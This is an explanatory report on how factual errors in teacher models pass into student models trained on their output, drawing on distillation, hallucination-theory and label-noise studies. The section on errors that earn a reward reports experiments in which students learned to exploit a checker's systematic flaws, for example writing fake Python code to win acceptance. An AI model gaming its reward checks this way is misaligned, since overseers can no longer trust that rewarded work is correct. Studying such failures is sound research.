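# How the factual errors of teacher models pass into the models trained on their output

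## How a false claim passes from one model to another

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. It learns to do this from very large amounts of existing text, a growing part of which comes from other language models. Researchers call the model that supplies the text the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. If the teacher's text contains a false statement, the student may repeat it and use it when reasoning about other subjects, but sometimes the student gives the correct answer despite the teacher's error. Whether the student adopts an error depends largely on the kind of error and the form in which it receives the teacher's text.

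A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every position in a training text, the model gives each possible next token a probability. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that really came next. Over the whole text, this maximises the sum of log P(next token | preceding tokens) (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Developers first train the model on up to trillions of tokens, largely from online sources (pretraining), and then on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers (fine-tuning).

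According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the most basic reason models produce falsehoods is that the training formula does not account for truth, so training favours a plausible continuation over a true one. Even when a model lacks the answer, the text it rates most probable reads as smoothly and confidently as a correct reply would.

Synthetic data is training text written by a model, whether or not the model worked from a real document. Distillation means deliberately training a student model to reproduce a teacher's answers, text or word probabilities, usually because the student is smaller and cheaper to run. Developers also use synthetic data because human text is running short. Van Duijn and colleagues reproduce a 2024 projection that training sets will use up the public stock of human text by about 2028. They draw the process as a loop, since a student can later become the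 teacher of another model.

### Four routes from teacher to student

Suppose a town called Varnholt has a founding charter dated 1847. The teacher's training data mentions the town a few times but never gives the date. If a user asks when the town was founded, the teacher might assign 30% probability to 1874, 20% to 1847, 10% to 1862 and a little to each of many other years. How much of that uncertainty passes to the student depends on how the student learns from the teacher's output.

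Training the student to match the teacher's word probabilities preserves the most information from the teacher. The developer runs both models over the same text and penalises the student for every difference between its probabilities and the teacher's. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all tokens of q·log(q/p), where q is the teacher's probability for a token and p is the student's. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. If the teacher puts 30% on 1874 and 20% on 1847, a student that matches it perfectly does the same. Developers often flatten both distributions first, so that the student learns more from the teacher's relative confidence in the less likely options. This method requires the teacher's probabilities, but a developer who distils from a commercial model over the internet usually gets only its text.

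Copying the teacher's uncertainty accurately can still make a student worse. Suppose the student had been trained on the charter and already gave 1847 a probability of 80%. Training it to match the teacher would lower that figure towards the teacher's 20%. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) describes this problem in a 3-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The median gain from the teacher's supervision was 4% where the teacher was accurate but only 0.5% where it was uncertain. In those uncertain cases, the student had often been more certain than the teacher before distillation.

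Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers discards the probabilities. The teacher must name one year, and 30% of the time it names 1874. When it does, the student is trained to assign 1874 a probability of 100%. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) found that students trained on one response per question produce distributions too narrow to reflect the teacher's uncertainty. Collecting k responses to the same question partly corrects this, and the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/k. A developer who asked about Varnholt fifty times and kept every answer would give the student a distribution of answers close to the teacher's original probabilities.

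Synthetic documents used for pretraining may mention the date only in passing, as when the teacher writes a regional guide or textbook chapter that describes Varnholt as a market town dating from 1874. The teacher's uncertainty can still show in the wording ("around 1870") or in disagreement between documents it wrote separately. Within one document the uncertainty tends to disappear, because a model uses the words it has already generated as input for later ones. If the opening paragraph gives 1874, a later paragraph would naturally mention a centenary in 1974. The student is then trained on a guess along with details that seem to confirm it. Starting from human-written text doesn't reliably prevent errors either. According to van Duijn and colleagues, synthetic data inherits errors and hallucinations even when it is generated from human text.

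When generated web pages are scraped unplanned, a model can learn from a teacher without anyone deciding to use one. Somebody publishes the guide to the region, a crawler collects the page, and a later developer trains on the collection. Common Crawl, a non-profit snapshot of the web that many developers use, holds billions of pages. The cleaning steps that van Duijn and colleagues list include giving more weight to sources such as Wikipedia and books, stripping out menus and boilerplate, removing duplicates, and filtering hate speech. A well-written sentence with a wrong year can pass through all of these steps. The teacher's hedges reach the student only if the publisher left them in. The page also carries no sign that a model wrote it, and five sites that reword the same guess look like five separate sources.

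### Kinds of error, and what counts as a belief

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as content that is fluent and grammatical but factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. This definition covers more than falsehoods. In one of their examples, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797, which may well be true but appears nowhere in the reference text. This report similarly uses "hallucination" to mean a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. By that definition, the teacher hallucinates about Varnholt even when it happens to say 1847.

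How much of a teacher's error a student learns depends largely on whether the mistakes have a pattern. Random errors vary from one sample or case to the next. If the teacher answers the same question with 1874, then 1862, then 1891, a student trained on many such answers can average out some of the error. A systematic error recurs in the same form, so the student can learn it as a fact or a rule. For example, the teacher might answer 1874 in ninety samples out of a hundred, or it might date every town by the year its railway station opened.

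The developer's settings can turn a scattered error into a consistent one. In the Varnholt example, the teacher gives 1874 a probability of only 30%, so random sampling would produce a mix of dates. A developer who always takes the teacher's most probable answer gets 1874 every time.

"Belief" is a loaded word for a program, and it carries no claim about consciousness here. A model believes a version of a fact if it prefers that version stably across three measurements:

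- What does it answer? The tester asks directly when Varnholt dates from.
- Which version gets more probability? The tester feeds the model one sentence with 1847 in it and the same sentence with 1874, and compares the scores. This can reveal a preference that a single sampled answer hides.
- Which version does it use when reasoning about something else? The tester asks whether a traveller in 1860 could have stayed the night in Varnholt. A model that works from 1874 will say there was no town yet.

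These measurements can disagree. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes the reversal curse, in which models that learn a fact in one direction fail to answer reliably when the question is reversed. A student model may well give 1874 as Varnholt's founding date but fail to name Varnholt when asked which town was founded in 1874. A wrong answer to one question is therefore weak evidence that the model holds a false belief, and experiments must determine how much false text it takes to instil one.

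### One wrong date, and a second one that nobody taught

Suppose a developer asks the teacher for the founding dates of 10,000 towns and fine-tunes a student on the replies without checking them. The teacher gives the correct date for most of them. It has not learned the date for Varnholt, so it follows the pattern of similar sentences, which usually contain a nineteenth-century year, and incorrectly answers 1874. Each training pass over that example shifts the student's parameters slightly, making 1874 more probable after a question about Varnholt. When a user later asks the student when the town was founded, it answers 1874. This is an inherited error, a specific false claim that the student repeats because the teacher's text contained it.

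The same user now asks about Estwick, a town that was not among the 10,000 and about which the student has no information. The student answers 1868, although no teacher ever made that claim. It learned the habit of giving a year, called induced guessing, from 10,000 questions about towns, each answered with a year and none with an admission of ignorance.

Correcting every date in the teacher's replies stops the student from learning a false date for Varnholt, but it doesn't remove the cause of the guess about Estwick. Fact-checking the teacher's text therefore deals with inherited errors but can leave induced guessing untouched. One way to tell the two apart is to replace 1874 in the training text with another wrong year and train the student again. If the error was inherited, the student will repeat the new year. A guess about Estwick can't be changed this way, because no sentence in the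 training text gives the date the student guessed.

Training a model on true statements can make it less accurate. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned models on 16,000 questions and answers derived from Wikipedia. Half were facts that the model already gave reliably, and half were facts that it had never got right in preliminary tests. They then tracked accuracy on a separate set of facts that the model had known well before fine-tuning. For a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unfamiliar facts. When the researchers left out the unfamiliar facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

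When a model trained on new facts starts getting old ones wrong, the cause seems to be mostly something other than a copied habit of guessing. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that interference between similar facts is a main cause. They compared this explanation with two others, copied guessing and limited storage capacity, by training a model on invented facts about invented entities. When the entities had name-like labels such as "Bergadena", the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the labels were random strings, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. A habit of guessing should have done similar damage in both cases. Their accuracy figures cover only questions that the model could answer beforehand, so they measure lost knowledge and not a student's readiness to answer questions it never knew the answer to.

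*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) considers a form of distillation in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher, which has extra evidence, supplies the target probabilities for each token. For example, a teacher given Varnholt's charter might put 99% on 1847. The student is not given the charter, yet training pushes it towards the same 99%. Everything the teacher conveyed was true, but the student has learned to be certain without the evidence that justified the certainty.

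A teacher can also pass on its own unjustified confidence. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examines questions that students answered correctly by majority vote before distillation but incorrectly afterwards. In some of these failures, the student confidently invented an answer. This was most common on questions of factual recall, and the paper attributes it to the teacher's reward-based training. The right answer often still appeared among sixteen attempts but lost the vote. The failures were sorted by hand and by a language model, so the results are better evidence of which kinds of failure occurred than of what caused them.

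One remedy is to include training examples that answer "I don't know". *Deep Learning for Physicists* recommends fine-tuning models this way on questions they cannot reliably answer. But when a teacher model writes the examples, the "I don't know" answers mark the gaps in the teacher's knowledge, and a smaller student will usually have more gaps, in different places.

### How often current teachers guess

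Models that could serve as teachers today still guess often, though some guess far less than others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with its AA-Omniscience benchmark. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model gets 3,000 open-ended questions in the current version, once each, without search or other tools. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, and GPT-6.2 Sol on 55%. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

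These rates are shares of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not of all its answers. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* from Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by the total of wrong answers, partial answers and questions not attempted. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the 3,000 questions correctly, which leaves about 1,260. Eleven percent of those is roughly 140 wrong answers, or less than 5% of the whole test. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. With a guessing rate of 50%, that implies about 65% right and 17% wrong, or some 500 false answers. Opus answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but if a developer used these questions to build a student's training set, Opus would still put three or four times as many false statements into it.

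The guessing rate has both fallen and risen in newer models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded rates of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the benchmark. On the current version, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for its successor. The rate also varies with reasoning effort: Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high. A model can have a low rate without knowing much, as LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, does at 8%.

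Models guess partly because of how developers and testers score them. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that most tests reward correct answers and do not penalise wrong ones, so models score better by attempting every question, and laboratories have an incentive to train them to do so.

These percentages don't estimate how much of a synthetic training set is false. The questions are hard and the models answer from memory, whereas a developer can give a teacher easier subjects or a source document to work from. Each model also answers each question only once, so the percentages combine blind guesses with fixed misconceptions. Only repeated sampling could separate the two, by showing whether a wrong answer changes from one try to the next.

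## What probability theory predicts about inherited errors

A student can be more or less accurate than its teacher, depending on how the teacher's wrong answers are spread. Suppose a developer asks the teacher one question a thousand times and trains a student on every reply. In Case A, the teacher gives the right answer 60% of the time and each of four wrong answers 10% of the time. A student that learns these proportions exactly and answers at random in the same proportions is wrong 40% of the time. If it always gives its most probable answer instead, it is never wrong, because the right answer is six times as probable as any other.

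In Case B, the teacher is right 45% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 55%. A student that answers in the same proportions is also wrong 55% of the time, but a student that always gives its most probable answer is now wrong every time, because that answer is the teacher's wrong one.

Choosing the most probable answer amounts to taking a vote among the teacher's replies. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if independent voters are each right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) explains that List and Goodin extended the theorem to votes with several options, where each voter only has to be more likely to pick the right answer than any single wrong one. A teacher that is right only 10% of the time meets this condition if its errors are spread evenly over 90 wrong answers.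 The teacher in the Varnholt example does not, because it answers 1874 30% of the time and the true date, 1847, only 20% of the time.

With only a few replies, the outcome of the vote depends partly on luck. The table shows how often the most common reply is right, with ties broken at random.

| Independent replies | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 5 | 84% | 41% |
| 25 | over 99% | 31% |
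| 101 | over 99% | 16% |

A real training set would probably contain both kinds of question. If 70% resemble Case A and 30% resemble Case B, a student that samples its answers gets 44.5% wrong, while one that always gives its most probable answer gets 30% wrong. But on the Case B questions, the second student never gives the right answer, which the teacher gave almost half the time. If fewer than about 53% of the questions resemble Case A, the second student also gets more answers wrong overall than the first.

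Even in Case A, the student has no information that the teacher lacked. The teacher would also have been right every time if the developer had set it to give its most probable answer. To be more accurate than the teacher at that setting, a student needs information from somewhere else, such as a second teacher, its own earlier training or a pattern that runs through many questions.

### What it takes for errors to cancel

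Random errors cancel when the student is trained on several independent answers to the same question, or when many questions share a rule. Suppose a teacher gets one addition problem in ten wrong, at random, and no problem appears twice in its text. If the student learns how to add, the wrong answers have little influence because they follow no rule. Something similar happens in experiments with randomly mislabelled handwritten digits.

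When a birthday appears only once in the teacher's output, the student has no other samples to compare it with, and no rule connects a person's name to a date. If the teacher is as unreliable as in Case A, that birthday has a 40% chance of being false. Choosing the most probable answer can't correct an error here, because the student has seen only one answer.

*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* works out the limits of averaging for linear regression, where the student fits a weighted sum to the teacher's noisy numerical answers. The student's expected squared error has three parts: the teacher's systematic error, a term proportional to the teacher's random noise, and the randomness in the true values themselves. Averaging several answers reduces only the noise term, leaving the systematic error unchanged.

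Language models tend to make systematic errors because a common association can override a fact the model has learned. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a prompt that describes a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity and offers Fermi and Einstein as choices. A model may still pick Einstein because his name so often appears alongside the theory. On 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists, eight model configurations gave wrong answers between 2.5% and 37% of the time in one setting. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. If the same association overrides the fact on every attempt, collecting more replies only makes the wrong answer look better supported.

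### When a student can outperform its teachers

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) studies when a model can outperform every expert it imitates. Each training answer comes from one of k experts, chosen at random. If fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x, a student with unlimited data learns the average, (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x). Transcendence means that the student's expected score is higher than the best expert's.

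A student that samples from this average can never achieve transcendence, because its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score. Zhang and colleagues therefore lower the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely outputs. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned, and near 0 it almost always gives the most probable answer. They prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence if and only if always choosing the most probable answer would beat the best expert.

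One expert can be enough if its errors are perfectly random. Suppose a question has 100 possible answers, and the expert picks one at random 90% of the time and gives the right one otherwise. The right answer has a probability of 10.9% and each wrong answer 0.9%, so an expert who is wrong 89% of the time could in theory train a student that is always right. Pooling the answers of ten specialists, each reliable in one field and guessing at random in the other nine, gives the same probabilities. Both results depend on guesses that don't favour any particular wrong answer.

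For a practical test, Zhang and colleagues trained chess models with 50 million parameters on human games from the website Lichess. They capped the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 or 1500 for each model, then had each model play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached ratings of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. The researchers' explanation is that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random blunders, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who does the same. The stronger players' moves did vary less in common positions, which fits this explanation, but three datasets provide only limited evidence for it.

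Unlike facts, chess positions rarely repeat after the opening, so the models could not just pick the most common move from identical positions and must have drawn on similar ones. The chess result is therefore better evidence that models can learn a shared pattern than that they can correct isolated facts.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to facts. The researchers invented a web of entities and relations, created simulated experts who each knew part of it, and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the experts' writing. When an expert did not know a fact, they substituted a random entity of the same type, such as another country. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the student answered over 80% correctly at zero temperature. For each fact, roughly 20 experts gave the right answer while the other 80 gave random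 ones. At a temperature of 1, the student did about as well as a single expert.

The result shows that voting can recover arbitrary facts, but the researchers designed the data so that the errors were independent. Abreu and colleagues point out that people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions. A student may still do well if experts write more about what they know. For two experts a and b, the condition is that the average of (rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b) over the test questions is positive, where r is an expert's accuracy on a question and g is the chance that the training answer came from that expert.

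If a developer sends the same questions to two teacher models and keeps every reply, gₐ and g_b are equal. The product is then zero for every question, and the student gains nothing from the teachers' different specialities beyond what a vote provides. The advantage would return if each teacher declined questions it couldn't answer correctly, because each would then supply answers mostly on its stronger subjects.

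A student can also combine facts from different experts to reach true conclusions that none of them held. Abreu and colleagues tested this with a model of 1 billion parameters and experts who made no errors. The student correctly answered 34% of the questions that required two experts' knowledge, against 20% for a simple shortcut, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. With unreliable teachers, combining facts also compounds their errors. If two facts each have an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that both are true is 81%.

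### Facts that appear once

A student model can make factual errors even if its teacher makes none. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The paper builds on a theorem from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which shows that errors like this can arise even when the training text contains no false statements.

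Suppose a training set contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people mentioned only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method due to Alan Turing, uses this share to predict that about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people absent from the training set. A model that predicts the source accurately has to assign about 20% of its probability to statements about such people. The training set doesn't show which of 365 dates is right for each of them, so nearly all of that probability goes to false dates.

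Kalai and Vempala prove that, with at least 99% probability over training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities depart from real frequencies. The bound works best where falsehoods vastly outnumber truths, as with claims about who ate what, where and when. Birthdays have only 364 false dates for each true one, which makes the third term about 82%, and the bound becomes useless.

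Kalai and colleagues replace that term with 2/364, or about half a percentage point, and extend the theorem to questions and to "I don't know" answers. In the example of 100 million statements, their formula gives a minimum error rate of 18% minus miscalibration. They also prove that some calibrated method has an error rate of at most about 20.1%, so the once-seen share is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

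The share of birthdays seen only once matters because it indicates how many people the model never encountered. A model could memorise all 20 million once-seen birthdays and still make false statements about those people, so the once-seen birthdays are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

The theorems rest on strong assumptions:

- The training examples are independent draws from one source, and all of them are true.
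- The facts are arbitrary, so nothing in the training set makes one unseen answer likelier than another.
- The model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often statements occur in the source.

Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because correcting a mismatch between their probabilities and the frequencies in the data lowers the training loss. Later training can push them away from it. A program can also avoid hallucinating entirely if it looks up answers in a database and replies "I don't know" when it finds none. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider hallucination inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after pretraining.

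Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction by varying how often facts recurred. In simple models that predict each item from the one before it, hallucination rose from about 0% to about 50% as the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%. Language models fine-tuned on invented biographies also hallucinated more when more of the biographies appeared only once. Both results moved in the direction the theory predicts, but the size of the effect varied between models, so the share of facts seen only once isn't enough to predict a particular model's error rate.

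The assumption that all unseen answers are equally likely is too pessimistic for some subjects. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, drop this assumption for scientific questions, because existing data make some untested ideas more plausible than others. In their experiments on materials and DNA sequences, models trained on more facts that appeared only once made more correct discoveries. If plausible untested ideas have an even chance of being true, the theory predicts one discovery for every hallucination among them. A student's unsupported guess is therefore more likely to be true in a subject with predictable patterns than in one made up of arbitrary facts, such as birthdays.

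These bounds leave out the errors that a student inherits from its teacher. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, explain that a "fact" in Kalai and Vempala's framework is anything the source of the training text can produce. If the source is a teacher that sometimes dates Varnholt to 1874, a student that repeats 1874 has not hallucinated by this definition. The theorem covers only the student's departures from the teacher, and the falsehoods it copies from the teacher add to its total errors. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that models copy errors from their training data but don't include this in their formal results.

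### What repetition changes

Having a teacher restate each fact many times would reduce the number of facts that appear once, on which the bound depends, without adding any information about the world. Fifty articles that date Varnholt to 1874 would remove the town from the count, and doing the same for every town could bring the count close to zero. But the Good–Turing estimate assumes independent observations, and fifty rewordings of one guess count as only one. The student would also know no more than before about towns the teacher never mentions.

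The number of documents therefore overstates the evidence. If k noisy answers have a pairwise correlation of r, their average is as precise as that of k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent answers. With 50 answers and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Large synthetic collections seem to repeat themselves sooner than web text does. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) measured how documents with nearly the same meaning accumulate as a collection grows. In a synthetic collection of 44 million documents, the number of these near-duplicates began to exceed the expected trend at about a tenth of the size at which it did in web text.

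Repetition can still reduce hallucination. Late in fine-tuning a small model, T5-small, Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the training examples ten times. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%, and accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. The model became overconfident about the repeated facts and generated uncertain ones less often. In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%.

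All the repeated statements in that experiment were true. If a developer repeated a teacher's false statements instead, the student would presumably become overconfident in those too. It might invent fewer dates of its own while repeating 1874 more reliably. Restating a claim is useful when the claim is already known to be true, but it is not evidence that the claim is true.

### Errors over several generations

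When each student becomes the next teacher, the outcome depends on how many errors each generation corrects and how many it adds. As an illustration, let e be the share of facts that the current model gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the next model corrects, and n the share of correct facts that it gets newly wrong. Then

next error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)n.

In this example, the first model makes no errors, and each later generation gets 2% of its teacher's correct facts wrong. If no generation corrects anything, the error rate reaches about 18% after ten generations and continues towards 100%. If each generation corrects 20% of the errors it inherits, the rate is about 8% after ten generations and settles near 9%. In general, the rate settles at n/(n + c), where n is the share of correct facts each generation gets wrong and c is the share of inherited errors it corrects.

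The same formula shows when a student is more accurate than its teacher. With c at 20% and n at 2%, a teacher that is wrong on 20% of facts produces a student that is wrong on 17.6%, but a teacher that is wrong on 5% produces a student that is wrong on 5.9%. A more accurate teacher is harder to improve on because it leaves the student fewer errors to correct and more correct facts to get wrong.

The most serious simplification is the assumption that every error is equally likely to be corrected. A student can correct any error in Case A and no errors in Case B. Suppose students always correct errors about one fifth of the facts and never correct errors about the rest, instead of having a 20% chance of correcting each error. After ten generations, the error rate is then about 15% instead of 8%, and it keeps climbing towards 80%. An average correction rate from a single round of training could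 therefore make a long chain look much safer than it is.

The recursion also leaves out fresh human text, filtering and the possibility that a model declines to answer. It treats each fact as either right or wrong, whereas a model may give the right answer a probability of 45%, and the next generation may lose it. And it assumes that errors don't cause other errors, but a student that has learned a false founding date may generate false anniversaries, which its own students then learn. The values of 2% and 20% are invented, and only experiments that pass facts through a chain of models can measure the real ones.

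## Training on random mistakes and on consistent ones

When researchers put errors into the training data themselves, they know which answers are wrong and whether the mistakes follow a pattern. The early experiments of this kind used pictures. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained a small neural network on 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With correct labels, the network misread 1.01% of the digits in a separate test set. The researchers then gave each training label a 50% chance of changing to one of the other nine digits, and the test error rose only to 2.29%. With 80% of the labels wrong, the error was 8.23%, so the network was still far more accurate than the labels it learned from.

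Each image kept the same label throughout training, but the network could learn from the labels on thousands of similar images. The training set contains about 5,000 sevens, most of them with a bar across the top and a slanting stroke below. At an error rate of 80%, about 1,000 of these carry the label 7, while each of the other nine digits appears on only about 440. All of these labels adjust the parameters that respond to bars and slanting strokes, so the network learns to predict 7, the most common label, for such images.

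Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added 100 randomly labelled images of digits for every correctly labelled one. Only about 11 labels in 101 were right, compared with 10 from guessing, yet a network still read 91% of the test digits correctly. They attribute this to the way training averages the adjustments from a batch of examples. The adjustments from random labels roughly cancel, leaving those from the correct labels, which are slightly more frequent. Larger batches made the networks more tolerant of noise, which fits this explanation. The remaining signal is weak, so the network needs more correct examples as the noise increases. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 2,000 when each came with ten random labels, and 10,000 when each came with fifty.

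Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that certain networks with unlimited data reach the best achievable accuracy if the errors are spread evenly over all the wrong answers and the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of possible answers. For ten digits the limit is 90%, where the right label is no more common than any single wrong one. Guan and colleagues set a similar condition on their own result, which holds "provided the teacher's errors are random".

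### When the wrong labels agree

Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, compared random errors with consistent ones. In one version of the digit data, each wrong label was a random digit. In the other, all the mislabelled images of a digit got the same wrong label, as if a teacher who misread a 7 always took it for a 1. The researchers kept only a twentieth of the images, which made the task harder. With 30% of the labels wrong, the network scored 91.2% when the errors were random and 80.7% when they were consistent. It scored 88.6% even with half of its labels randomly wrong, compared with 66.7% when 40% were consistently wrong.

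Even in the systematic version, the right label was the most common one, so a student with enough data should have learned it. But in a small sample, a lead of 70 to 30 is harder to detect than a lead of 70 to 3. Rolnick and colleagues used more images and found that errors that favored one wrong label did little extra harm until that label was about as common as the right one.

Random errors can also do as much harm as consistent ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, Shen and Sanghavi's network scored 73.6% with random errors and 73.5% with consistent ones. They used a much larger network for the photographs, and it may have memorised both kinds of wrong label. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a case where consistent errors did less harm than random ones, in training reward models, which score a language model's answers. Shifting all the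 training ratings by a constant amount hardly changed performance on clean ratings, while random errors steadily lowered it.

Students tend to learn correct answers before wrong ones, which gives them some protection. Shen and Sanghavi observed this with both random and systematic label errors. Zhao (2023), in *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher*, found something similar with a real teacher's mistakes. The teacher, Codex, had 175 billion parameters and marked the grammatical structure of English sentences, given 50 human examples. The student had 220 million parameters. It learned to match the teacher's better analyses before the worse ones, and partway through training some of its analyses were better than the ones it was learning to copy. Its final accuracy score was 77.2 out of 100, compared with the teacher's 74.5.

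Zhao then trained on only the analyses that the student had matched most closely, which raised the score to 78.1. This filter doesn't require knowing the right answers, so it would presumably keep a wrong answer that is easy to learn.

A student may benefit even from a teacher of its own size. *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (Das and Sanghavi, 2023) analysed a student that copies a teacher of the same design, which was trained on noisy labels. In linear regression, copying the teacher more closely reduces the student's error from random noise but increases its systematic error. This trade-off is more worthwhile when the original labels are noisier.

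### Errors that spread, and errors that earn a reward

A mistake in a text can cause further mistakes, whereas a wrong label on a picture affects nothing else in the training set. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, trained a 410-million-parameter language model on worked additions of numbers with up to ten digits. They first changed digits at random after a program had completed the working correctly. The model learned to add perfectly even with 70% of the digits wrong, and failed only at 90%. They then introduced errors while the program was still calculating, so that later steps built on them. Above an error rate of 50%, the model learned none of the tasks, and lower rates also did damage.

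Havrilla and Iyer suggest that a model can ignore one bad step if the steps around it are sound, but not if everything after the mistake follows from it. The false centenary in the Varnholt guide likewise followed from an earlier mistake. When the researchers trained the model on answers without the worked steps, its accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the share of corrupted examples.

A model can also teach by marking a student's work. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the student writes several answers, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls a checker's error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on another property, such as the answer's format or a keyword. A student can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but not random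 ones.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested both kinds on models with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters that were learning to add and subtract decimals. Random marking errors slowed the learning but hardly changed the final result. A checker that wrongly rejected correct answers in a certain format had much the same effect, because the student stopped using the format. Wrongly accepting bad answers did more harm:

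- When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the student improved but stopped short of its normal level.
- When the checker accepted any answer containing "python", the student ended up with almost no correct answers. It had learned to write something that looked like Python code, with an arbitrary number as the result.

The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. A student could collapse even if the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first.

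### One right solution and one wrong one

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) asked whether language models favour correct answers when the training text contains right and wrong ones equally often. The main training text contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the wrong solutions contained random errors. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x equals 2x + 15, but the wrong solution might give 2x + 11. In the other version, one false rule produced all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem. One such rule multiplies only the first term in a bracket, so that a(b + c) becomes ab + c.

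Krestnikov trained models from scratch on these texts and measured

share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + Σ P(wrongᵢ)],

where the sum covers every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for that problem. With random errors there were 12 on average, of which only one appeared in the training text. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in the text would put half of its probability on the correct solution and half on the wrong one it had seen. A share of 50% therefore means no preference.

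| Model parameters | Share against random errors | Share against one false rule | Usual pairwise test, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 87.4% |

The largest of these models gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability when the errors were random, a real but modest preference. When the errors followed one false rule, models of every size showed no preference for the correct solution. Their figures fell just below 50% mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to receive more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the 86-million-parameter models gave the correct one 49.3%.

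Small models put some probability on wrong solutions that never appeared in training, so their low figures don't show that they preferred errors. Krestnikov estimated the size of this effect by training models on a related set of problems with no wrong solutions. The correct answer should then have received 100%, but it got 99.7% at 86 million parameters and only 64.1% at 3.5 million. An effect that large could hide a small preference for the truth. The size at which a preference appears also depends on the text. In a second collection, where correct and wrong solutions belonged to different problems, the share was already 57.6% at 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

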